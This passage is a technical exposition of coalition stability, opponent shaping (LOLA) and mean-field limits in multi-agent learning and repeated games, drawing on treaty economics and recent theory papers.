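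If a member leaves, it cuts its effort from $k$ to 1, and the remaining members cut theirs from $k$ to $k-1$. The leaver saves $(k^2-1)/2$ in costs and loses $2(k-1)$ in benefits, for a net gain of

$$\frac{(k-1)(k-3)}{2}$$

A member that leaves a coalition of two loses half a point, and one that leaves a coalition of three neither gains nor loses. In any larger coalition, every member gains by leaving. The formula doesn't depend on the group size N, so three is the largest stable coalition in a group of any size. The table shows the payoffs for a group of ten.

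| Coalition size | Total effort | Each member | Each outsider | A member that leaves |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

The stable coalition raises total effort from 10 to 16, but the best total would be 100. Outsiders gain more from the coalition than its members do.

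Economists apply the same kind of test to environmental treaties. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies treaties that no third party can enforce. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, uses models of this kind. One version gives a stable agreement of three countries, while another can't sustain an agreement of any size, so the number three depends on the particular costs and benefits.

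Suppose that a coalition in the public goods game contributes only if doing so benefits its members. At $m=0.6$, two members are enough to benefit, and a third would do better outside. The stable coalition therefore has two members, who earn 0.2 points each and give every outsider 1.2. With the multiplier fixed at 1.2, a coalition in a group of ten needs nine members to benefit. It is stable because the others would stop contributing if one member left, but its members earn only 0.08 points each.

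In that example, a large coalition is possible only because there is little to gain. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, also finds that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three to at least 200. Real treaties are often large, and Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, gives an average of 25 countries. But FAO argues that treaties with many signatories probably require little more than countries would do anyway, so a large membership is weak evidence of cooperation.

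If the game is repeated, players can threaten to stop cooperating forever after any departure, but the threat isn't credible. It would work if players believed it: with all ten players in the effort model making the threat, a discount factor of one half is enough to keep everyone in, and the same holds for any N. But if one player left, the other nine could earn 41.5 each by continuing to cooperate without it, compared with 9.5 each if they carried out the threat.

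The FAO study therefore considers only punishments that the remaining countries wouldn't want to renegotiate. In its example of payments for conservation, the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation rises from 3 to 71 as the potential gain for 20 countries falls from 1,823 to 0.02.

### What could bind learning agents together

Agents that share parameters can't leave a coalition one at a time, but they may still put in less effort than is best for the coalition. The copies settle at 1 unit of effort, like separate learners, if each copy's update accounts only for how its own effort affects its own reward. They settle at $k$ units if training evaluates a change in all $k$ copies at once, as evolution strategies can, because each copy then benefits from the others' extra effort.

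Training agents as a group can keep them acting as a coalition even if they have separate networks. Souly and colleagues selected whole groups of shapers, so a shaper that did well at its partners' expense had no particular advantage. The coalition may not last once this training ends. In the effort model, if a member of a ten-player coalition goes on learning from its own reward alone, it saves 9.5 points by reducing its effort from 10 to 9 and loses only 1.

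A contract would have to make leaving unprofitable. In the same coalition, a member gains 31.5 points by leaving, so the penalty must be at least that large. A player would do better still by never signing, unless the contract took effect only when everybody signed. Software might enforce such a condition automatically, removing the temptation to renegotiate after someone leaves. Treaties sometimes contain a similar clause. FAO mentions a plant protection agreement, signed by 22 countries, that ends automatically depending on its number of parties.

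### Coalitions against outsiders

Some coalitions gain only by taking from others. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes et al., 2020) studies learning where players face an "alliance dilemma". Such a dilemma can arise even though the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose that two of three players can help each other. When one helps, it loses 1 point, its ally gains 3, and the third player loses 2. If both allies help, they gain 2 points each and the outsider loses 4. Yet each ally would do better by accepting help without giving any.

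The two allies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and a method that teaches pairs to reciprocate could hold their alliance together. They would then cooperate fully, but global welfare would be no higher, because their gains would come entirely from the outsider's losses.

A coalition can also extort outsiders without harming itself if its members can respond to each player separately. Suppose each of ten players meets every other player once a round, and helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 3. If everybody helps, each player gets 18 points a round. But suppose nine allies always help one another, and help the tenth player only 40% of the time after it helps them and never otherwise. The outsider still gains 0.2 points from each pair by helping, so a naive learner could learn to help. It would then get 1.8 points a round, while each ally would get 18.6.

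This coalition needs no contract to hold together, because an ally that treated the outsider fairly would lose 0.6 points. A lone extortioner could make the same demand in its own pair, but the outsider would still get 16.2 points a round in total. If players could choose their partners, the outsider could also avoid a lone extortioner, but against a coalition of nine it would have no other partner to choose.

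## What is left of shaping in very large populations?

If everyone responds only to the population average, a single learner's influence on the others disappears as the population grows. Shaping can still work when agents meet in pairs, when a coalition makes up a fixed share of the population, or when one player is big enough to affect everyone directly.

### How the shaping term shrinks

Suppose each player $i$ has a policy that is a single number $\theta^i$, and receives a return $V^i=u(\theta^i,\bar\theta)$ that depends only on this number and the average $\bar\theta$ over all N players. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the derivatives of $u$ with respect to the player's own policy and the average, and let $u_{12}$ be the derivative of $u_1$ with respect to the average.

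The N-player LOLA formula multiplies two factors for each co-player. Each player accounts for 1/N of the average, so one unit of change in player $j$'s policy changes player $i$'s return by $u_2/N$. For the same reason, player $i$'s policy changes $j$'s gradient by only about $u_{12}/N$. If all players have the same policy, the N−1 products add up to

$$\eta\,(N-1)\,\frac{u_2}{N}\,\frac{u_{12}}{N}\;\approx\;\frac{\eta\,u_2u_{12}}{N}$$

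Player $i$'s naive gradient approaches $u_1$, which does not shrink. So in a large enough population, a shaper learns almost exactly like a naive learner.

In the public goods game with a fixed marginal return $m$, a shaper's total return did not depend on group size. But that game has no large-population limit, because the payoff from full cooperation, $Nm-1$, grows without bound. With a fixed multiplier, payoffs stay bounded, but the return from shaping falls as $1/N^2$. This is faster than expected from the formula, because $u_{12}$ is zero in a linear game, leaving a smaller term, $\eta u_2u_{22}/N^2$, where $u_{22}$ is the second derivative with respect to the average.

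### Mean-field games

A mean-field game is a model of an infinite population, used to work out what one member should do. Lasry and Lions developed the theory in the mid-2000s, as did Huang, Malhamé and Caines. Researchers have since applied it to traffic, auctions and economic models, where agents are numerous and roughly interchangeable.

Its standard equilibrium consists of a policy $\pi$ and a population distribution $\mu$, which records how many agents are in each situation and what they do there. The two must fit together:

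- If an agent takes $\mu$ as given, no other policy gives it a higher return than $\pi$.
- If everyone follows $\pi$, the resulting distribution is $\mu$.

A driver choosing a route treats the traffic as given, although the traffic consists of drivers making the same choice. If one driver switches routes, the distribution of traffic stays the same, so the other drivers' rewards don't change, and neither does what they learn. An individual therefore has nothing to gain by shaping, however well it understands how the others learn.

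This argument assumes an infinite population before asking what an individual can do, so it may be misleading for a population that is large but finite. *When Are Agents Negligible?* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1995) examines the paradox that, in games played over time, the equilibria with a finite number of agents can be radically different from those with a continuum.

### When does one player stop mattering?

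Green (1980) and Sabourian (1990) studied repeated games in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and an anonymous aggregate, such as a market price. *Large nonanonymous repeated games* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 2001) credits them with showing that long-run players in large games of this kind behave myopically in any equilibrium. The players do what is best for them in the current round, because one player's action hardly affects how the others behave later. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky extended the result to aggregates that need not treat all players alike.

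Green and Sabourian's results require the aggregate to respond smoothly to what players do. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2026) gives an example in which it does not. Each player's payoff is the fraction of players who cooperate, minus a constant $c$ if that player cooperates. After every round, a public signal shows only whether everyone cooperated. If players stop cooperating forever after any defection, a discount factor of $c$ or more can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. One defection among a million players changes the signal, so no player is negligible.

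Noise removes this exception. Suppose each player does the opposite of what they chose 1% of the time. The next table shows how much one player can change the probability of a group outcome by choosing to cooperate rather than defect, when the others all mean to cooperate. The middle column uses whichever threshold gives the player the most influence.

| Players (N) | Everyone must cooperate | Best threshold | Effect on the share who cooperate |
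|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.12 | 0.00098 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.04 | 0.000098 |

With 1,000 players, at least one almost always fails to cooperate, so one more failure rarely changes whether everyone cooperated. A well-placed threshold gives each player much more influence over the outcome, but that influence still falls by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$ each time the population grows tenfold.

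Players' average influence on a collective outcome declines as their number $N$ grows, whatever rule decides the outcome. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, define a player's influence as how much it can change the probability of a collective outcome. They prove that influence is greatest when players' signals are identically distributed and a simple majority decides. *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* (2018) puts the players' total influence under majority rule at order $\sqrt N$, so the average is of order $1/\sqrt N$.

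There is also a limit, independent of N, on how many players can have more than a given influence $\alpha$. In an example from *The Player's Effect* (2008), each player votes with probability $p$ and is equally likely to vote either way. About $1/(p\alpha^2)$ players can then each have an influence of $\alpha$. If everyone votes, roughly 10,000 players can each have an influence of one percentage point, even in a population of a billion. With less noise, more players can have this much influence, but their number is still limited.

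A public good that appears only when the number of contributors passes a threshold can slow the decline in shaping as the number of players $N$ grows. Its shaping term can fade as $1/\sqrt N$, compared with $1/N^2$ in the linear game. This slower decline requires the threshold to be close to the number of players who usually contribute, which changes as the players learn.

Levine and Pesendorfer point out that the noise in the aggregate must not disappear too quickly as N grows. Anonymity is less important. In *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) allow everyone to observe each small player's actions separately. If those observations are noisy and one large player controls a bounded number of actions, the equilibria still converge to those of a game with a continuum of small players.

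Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion using differential privacy, a condition under which changing one player's action barely changes the probability of any signal. If the signals are private enough, then in any equilibrium of the repeated game, players play close to an equilibrium of the one-round game in every round. Reinforcement learners usually add some noise by exploring.

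### How patience and monitoring must keep up with N

These older theorems hold players' patience fixed while N grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky let patience, N and the quality of monitoring vary together. They measure the quality of monitoring by channel capacity, $C$, the most information that one round's signals can carry about what the players did.

Their first theorem puts a limit on how far players can depart from myopic play. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount that players could gain on average by switching to their best action in a typical round. In any Nash equilibrium,

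$$\varepsilon\;\leq\;\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{C}{N}}\;\times\text{constant}$$

where the constant depends on the noise and the range of payoffs. Cooperating in a social dilemma means giving up such a gain. If $(1-\delta)N/C$ is very large, players can't give up much, and cooperation is impossible.

The proof builds on a bound from *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023). Earlier arguments would rule out cooperation only when $(1-\delta)^2N$ was large compared with the information available. With $\delta=0.99$ and 10,000 players, $(1-\delta)^2N$ is 1, whereas $(1-\delta)N$ is 100.

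Whether $C$ grows in proportion to $N$ depends on what players observe. A market price or the total catch from a fishery carries a limited amount of information, however many players contribute to it, so players must become more patient in proportion to $N$. Separate ratings for each seller on a platform such as eBay carry information in proportion to $N$, so a fixed level of patience can be enough.

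Sugaya and Wolitzky's second theorem shows that this condition is nearly sufficient. Suppose random audits publicly reveal each player's action with a probability proportional to $C/N$. If $(1-\delta)N\log N/C$ goes to zero, equilibria can achieve almost any set of payoffs that leaves everyone better off than the one-round equilibrium.

A simple case shows how little monitoring each player may need. Suppose that a player gains 0.4 by not contributing and, if an audit catches it, loses 1 point in every later round. At $\delta=0.99$ that loss is worth 99 points, so auditing each player about 0.4% of the time is enough. This means about 4 audits a round among 1,000 players and 400 among 100,000. (The calculation leaves out accidental failures, which would lead to some undeserved punishment.)

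Collective punishment, such as making the whole group suffer whenever too few players contribute, scales far worse. If the threshold is strict, accidental failures trigger punishment constantly, and if it is lenient, one player's choice hardly ever decides whether the group is punished. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that such incentives fail unless $1/(1-\delta)$ grows almost exponentially with N.

Suppose a player gains 0.4 by not contributing, in a game where payoffs differ by at most 1 and actions come out wrong 5% of the time. For that player to contribute, $1/(1-\delta)$, which is roughly the number of future rounds that matter to a player, must be at least 2.5 with 100 players, about 280 with 1,000 and more than $10^{18}$ with 10,000.

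Large groups of people that cooperate tend to use targeted punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite Quebec's maple syrup federation, which monitors the sales of its more than 7,000 producers and can impound the syrup of anyone who breaks the rules. Producers have reason to fear losing their own syrup, whereas the threat of a general price war would do little to deter any one of them.

The theorems concern equilibria, which learners may never reach. But if naive learners converge to a Nash equilibrium, the same limits apply, whether or not a shaper helped them get there. A shaper can't make up for missing information by predicting gradients more accurately.

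Some agents may also never respond to incentives. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) proves another negative result for anonymous repeated games in which some players may always take the same action. Learners that have settled on defection and stopped exploring would behave much like these players.

### Random pairs in a population of 200,000

When agents interact in pairs, each has one partner at a time, however large the population is. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) uses this to simulate 200,000 agents, each with its own policy. At every step, the program shuffles the population, pairs the agents and updates each agent once using either naive policy gradients or LOLA. Because the games last only one round, the updates reduce to short matrix formulas, and a consumer graphics card can simulate thousands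 of steps in seconds.

In the stag hunt, a hare is worth 1 whatever the partner does. A stag is worth $s$ to each player if both hunt it, and a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Starting from policies that chose each animal about half the time, the naive population learned to hunt hare, while the LOLA population learned to hunt stag.

The update rule explains the difference. With $s=1.8$ and two agents that each hunt stag half the time, hunting stag gives an average reward of 0.9, so the naive gradient towards it is −0.10. LOLA adds a correction of −0.02 for the partner's predicted move and a shaping term of +0.20 because hunting stag teaches the partner to do the same. The total is +0.08. If all agents start with the same probability of hunting stag, naive learners move towards stag only when that probability is above 56%, whereas LOLA agents do so when it is above about 47%.

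The shaping term doesn't shrink as the population grows, but its benefit to the individual shaper does. An agent has a 1 in 199,999 chance of meeting the same partner at the next step and only about a 5% chance of meeting it again within 10,000 steps, so almost all the benefit of teaching that partner goes to other agents.

LOLA agents still shape their partners in a very large population, because they treat each partner as representative of the population and how it learns. An agent that could choose its own learning rule would have a reason to free-ride on the others' shaping. Random pairing therefore keeps the LOLA rule effective in a large population but doesn't give self-interested agents a reason to adopt it. They would have a reason only if the same pairs met often.

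The other two games show that shaping doesn't always make a population more cooperative. In Hawk-Dove, two Doves get 1 each, a Hawk takes 2 from a Dove, and two Hawks injure each other. If the injury payoff is −2, the mixed equilibrium is to play Hawk one-third of the time. A LOLA agent learning against itself settled on playing Hawk about 70% of the time. At that rate, each player averages −0.47, compared with 0.67 at the equilibrium.

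The LOLA population did not make this mistake. Like the naive population, it split into near-permanent Hawks and Doves in roughly the equilibrium proportions, though it took longer to stabilise. This is probably because an agent that is almost certain of its action learns very slowly, so LOLA has little learning to shape. The terms that LOLA adds are more than 600 times smaller when the partner plays one action with 99% probability than when it plays each with 50%. In mixed populations, LOLA agents made up about half of both the Hawks and the Doves, so they were about as likely as the other agents to become Hawks.

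In Rock-Paper-Scissors, naive learners formed three groups, each playing one action almost exclusively. Small imbalances then led agents to switch to whichever action beat the largest group, which started a cycle. LOLA agents all learned to play the three actions equally often, even when 70% of the population was naive.

Bouteiller and colleagues caution that random matching is what brings the population average close to a Nash equilibrium. In Hawk-Dove, permanent pairs would each settle on one Hawk and one Dove, so the average would be 50% Hawks. In all three games, LOLA can also influence how its opponents learn, which it could not do in a one-round linear public goods game.

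### A coalition with a fixed share

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the population adopts a common policy to maximise its members' average return. The coalition moves the population average by $\alpha$ for each unit of change in its policy, so it changes every outsider's gradient by $\alpha u_{12}$. The outsiders' response then moves the average by a share $1-\alpha$. The coalition's shaping term is

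$$\eta\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,u_2u_{12}$$

This formula doesn't contain $N$, so a coalition of 10% of the population has a shaping term of $0.09\,\eta u_2u_{12}$ whether the population is a thousand or a billion. Setting $\alpha=1/N$ gives the lone shaper's term again. The effect is largest when the coalition is half the population, because a larger coalition has fewer outsiders to steer.

The coalition still has to grow with the population, and each member has less effect on the result. A member that leaves reduces the coalition's share of the population by only 1/N, so it keeps almost all of the benefit. Self-interest alone is therefore even less likely to hold a very large coalition together than a small one.

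Bouteiller and colleagues' mixed populations also show how a fixed share of the population can matter, although their LOLA agents did not act as a coalition. In the stag hunt with $s=1.8$, the whole population came to hunt stag if more than 86% of the agents (172,000 out of 200,000) used LOLA. At $s=2$, the required share fell to zero, because naive learners then need only half the population to hunt stag, and about half did at the start.

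### One large player

A platform that sets everyone's fees or a regulator that sets everyone's taxes doesn't become less influential as more agents join. Mean-field theory has two ways to include such a player. One is the major–minor game, in which one major player affects every minor player directly, while each minor player has a negligible effect. The minor players respond to both the major player and the population distribution.

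In a leader–follower game, the leader commits to a choice $\lambda$ first. The followers then reach an equilibrium $\mu^*(\lambda)$, which the leader anticipates. If $U(\lambda,\mu)$ is the leader's payoff, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial\lambda}+\left(\frac{d\mu^*}{d\lambda}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial U}{\partial\mu}$$

The last term plays the same role as LOLA's shaping term, since it measures how much the leader benefits from changing what others do. It doesn't shrink with N. However, the formula assumes the followers have already adapted completely, so it leaves out the learning process that a shaper would try to exploit.

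Sugaya and Wolitzky's limits restrict the average incentive over all players, so a single large player can also still have a strong incentive. In one of their examples, one seller chooses the quality of a product for many buyers. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, so a signal that reveals its choice can sustain high quality, however many buyers there are.

### Steering a population that learns

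*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) replaces followers that reach equilibrium immediately with followers that learn. A mediator outside the game repeatedly announces a steering reward, a nonnegative payment for each action that may depend on what the population does. After each round, the mediator observes the population distribution and the experience of one randomly chosen agent, including noisy measurements of its rewards.

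The mediator does not need to know the agents' learning rule. Widmer and colleagues assume only that each agent has no adaptive regret, meaning that over any stretch of rounds, its total return falls short of the best fixed policy's by an amount that grows more slowly than the total number of rounds, $T$. Simple gradient methods can satisfy this condition.

Suppose agents have no preference between A and B, and the mediator wants 80% to choose A. If only 50% do so, the mediator using this method pays agents 0.6 for choosing A and nothing for choosing B. Once 70% choose A, the payment falls to 0.2, and at 80% it is zero. The average payment per agent therefore approaches zero as the population learns.

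In a game with several steps, the mediator may not know how actions lead to later situations, or therefore which distributions are possible. Widmer and colleagues solve this by rewarding agents for following a target policy, which the mediator chooses as the best policy under the most favourable model consistent with its data. The population reaches a good outcome if the model is right, and otherwise the mediator learns from the result. The mediator changes its target only when it has doubled its data on some action in some situation, which gives the agents time to adapt.

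The steering gap is the total difference between the best utility the mediator could get from a common policy and what it actually gets. With gradient learners, the upper bound on this gap grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so the bound on the average gap per round shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$. Halving this per-round bound takes 16 times as many rounds. If the mediator must also learn its own utility function, the per-round bound shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/6}$, and halving it takes 64 times as many rounds.

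These are guarantees about the very long run. In a small game with 10 steps, 10 situations and 4 actions, the bound after a million rounds is still roughly 200 times the largest possible gap. Steering could work much sooner in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish how soon.

Steering is also more expensive when agents have preferences of their own, because the mediator may have to keep paying them. Widmer and colleagues compare the mediator's spending with the cost of a "sandboxing" reward, which tops up every action to the highest reward the game allows. Their method costs more than this baseline, but the extra cost per round becomes negligible.

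The baseline can be wasteful. In the example with A and B, suppose agents get 0.4 from B and nothing from A, and the mediator knows only that rewards never exceed 1. Under sandboxing, the mediator pays 1 for A and 0.6 for B, an average of 0.92 per agent at the target. Paying 0.4 for A alone would also make the two equally attractive, for an average of 0.32. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper methods may exist. Both figures are per agent, so the total payment grows in proportion to the population.

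The method also assumes that the population's behaviour affects rewards but not how actions lead to new situations. That would exclude a fishery in which today's total catch changes tomorrow's stock. Widmer and colleagues list extending the theory to such cases as an open problem.

### Is there a mean-field theory of mutual shaping?

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a mean-field theory of large populations in which many agents shape one another. For naive learners, *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) derives equations for how the distribution of policies changes, and compares them with simulations of 1,000 agents using three learning methods. In a public goods game, its Q-learners eventually defected about 70% of the time. Bouteiller and colleagues overlook this work when they write that researchers had made no progress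 on a theory of populations driven by multi-agent reinforcement learning.

A similar equation could describe a population that follows the LOLA rule in random pairs. Let $\rho(\theta,t)$ be the density of agents with policy $\theta$ at time $t$, and let $g(\theta,\theta')$ be the update that such an agent makes after meeting one with policy $\theta'$. With small steps and a very large population,

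$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=-\nabla_\theta\cdot\left[\rho(\theta,t)\int g(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(\theta',t)\,d\theta'\right]$$

This would predict what a population of LOLA agents does, but it takes their learning rule as given. A theory of mutual shaping would need to extend the consistency that *COLA* imposes on two players to a whole population, so $g$ would depend on predictions that must be correct under $g$.

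The theory would also have to specify how payoffs change with N, who meets whom, and what agents observe. If agents respond only to a noisy population average, there may be almost no shaping left to explain. If they keep a fixed number of regular partners, each can still shape its partners, and the population average won't fully describe what happens.

How far ahead the shapers look matters as well. Suppose a shaper cares about the next $T$ updates and its influence on the others accumulates steadily. Its average benefit per update is then about

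$$\frac{\eta T\,u_2u_{12}}{2N}$$

as long as policies don't change too much. For a fixed $T$, this goes to zero as N grows. If $T$ grows in proportion to N, it does not. A theory that lets N become infinite first would therefore miss the very patient shapers, just as the standard equilibrium misses players that can still matter in a large but finite group.
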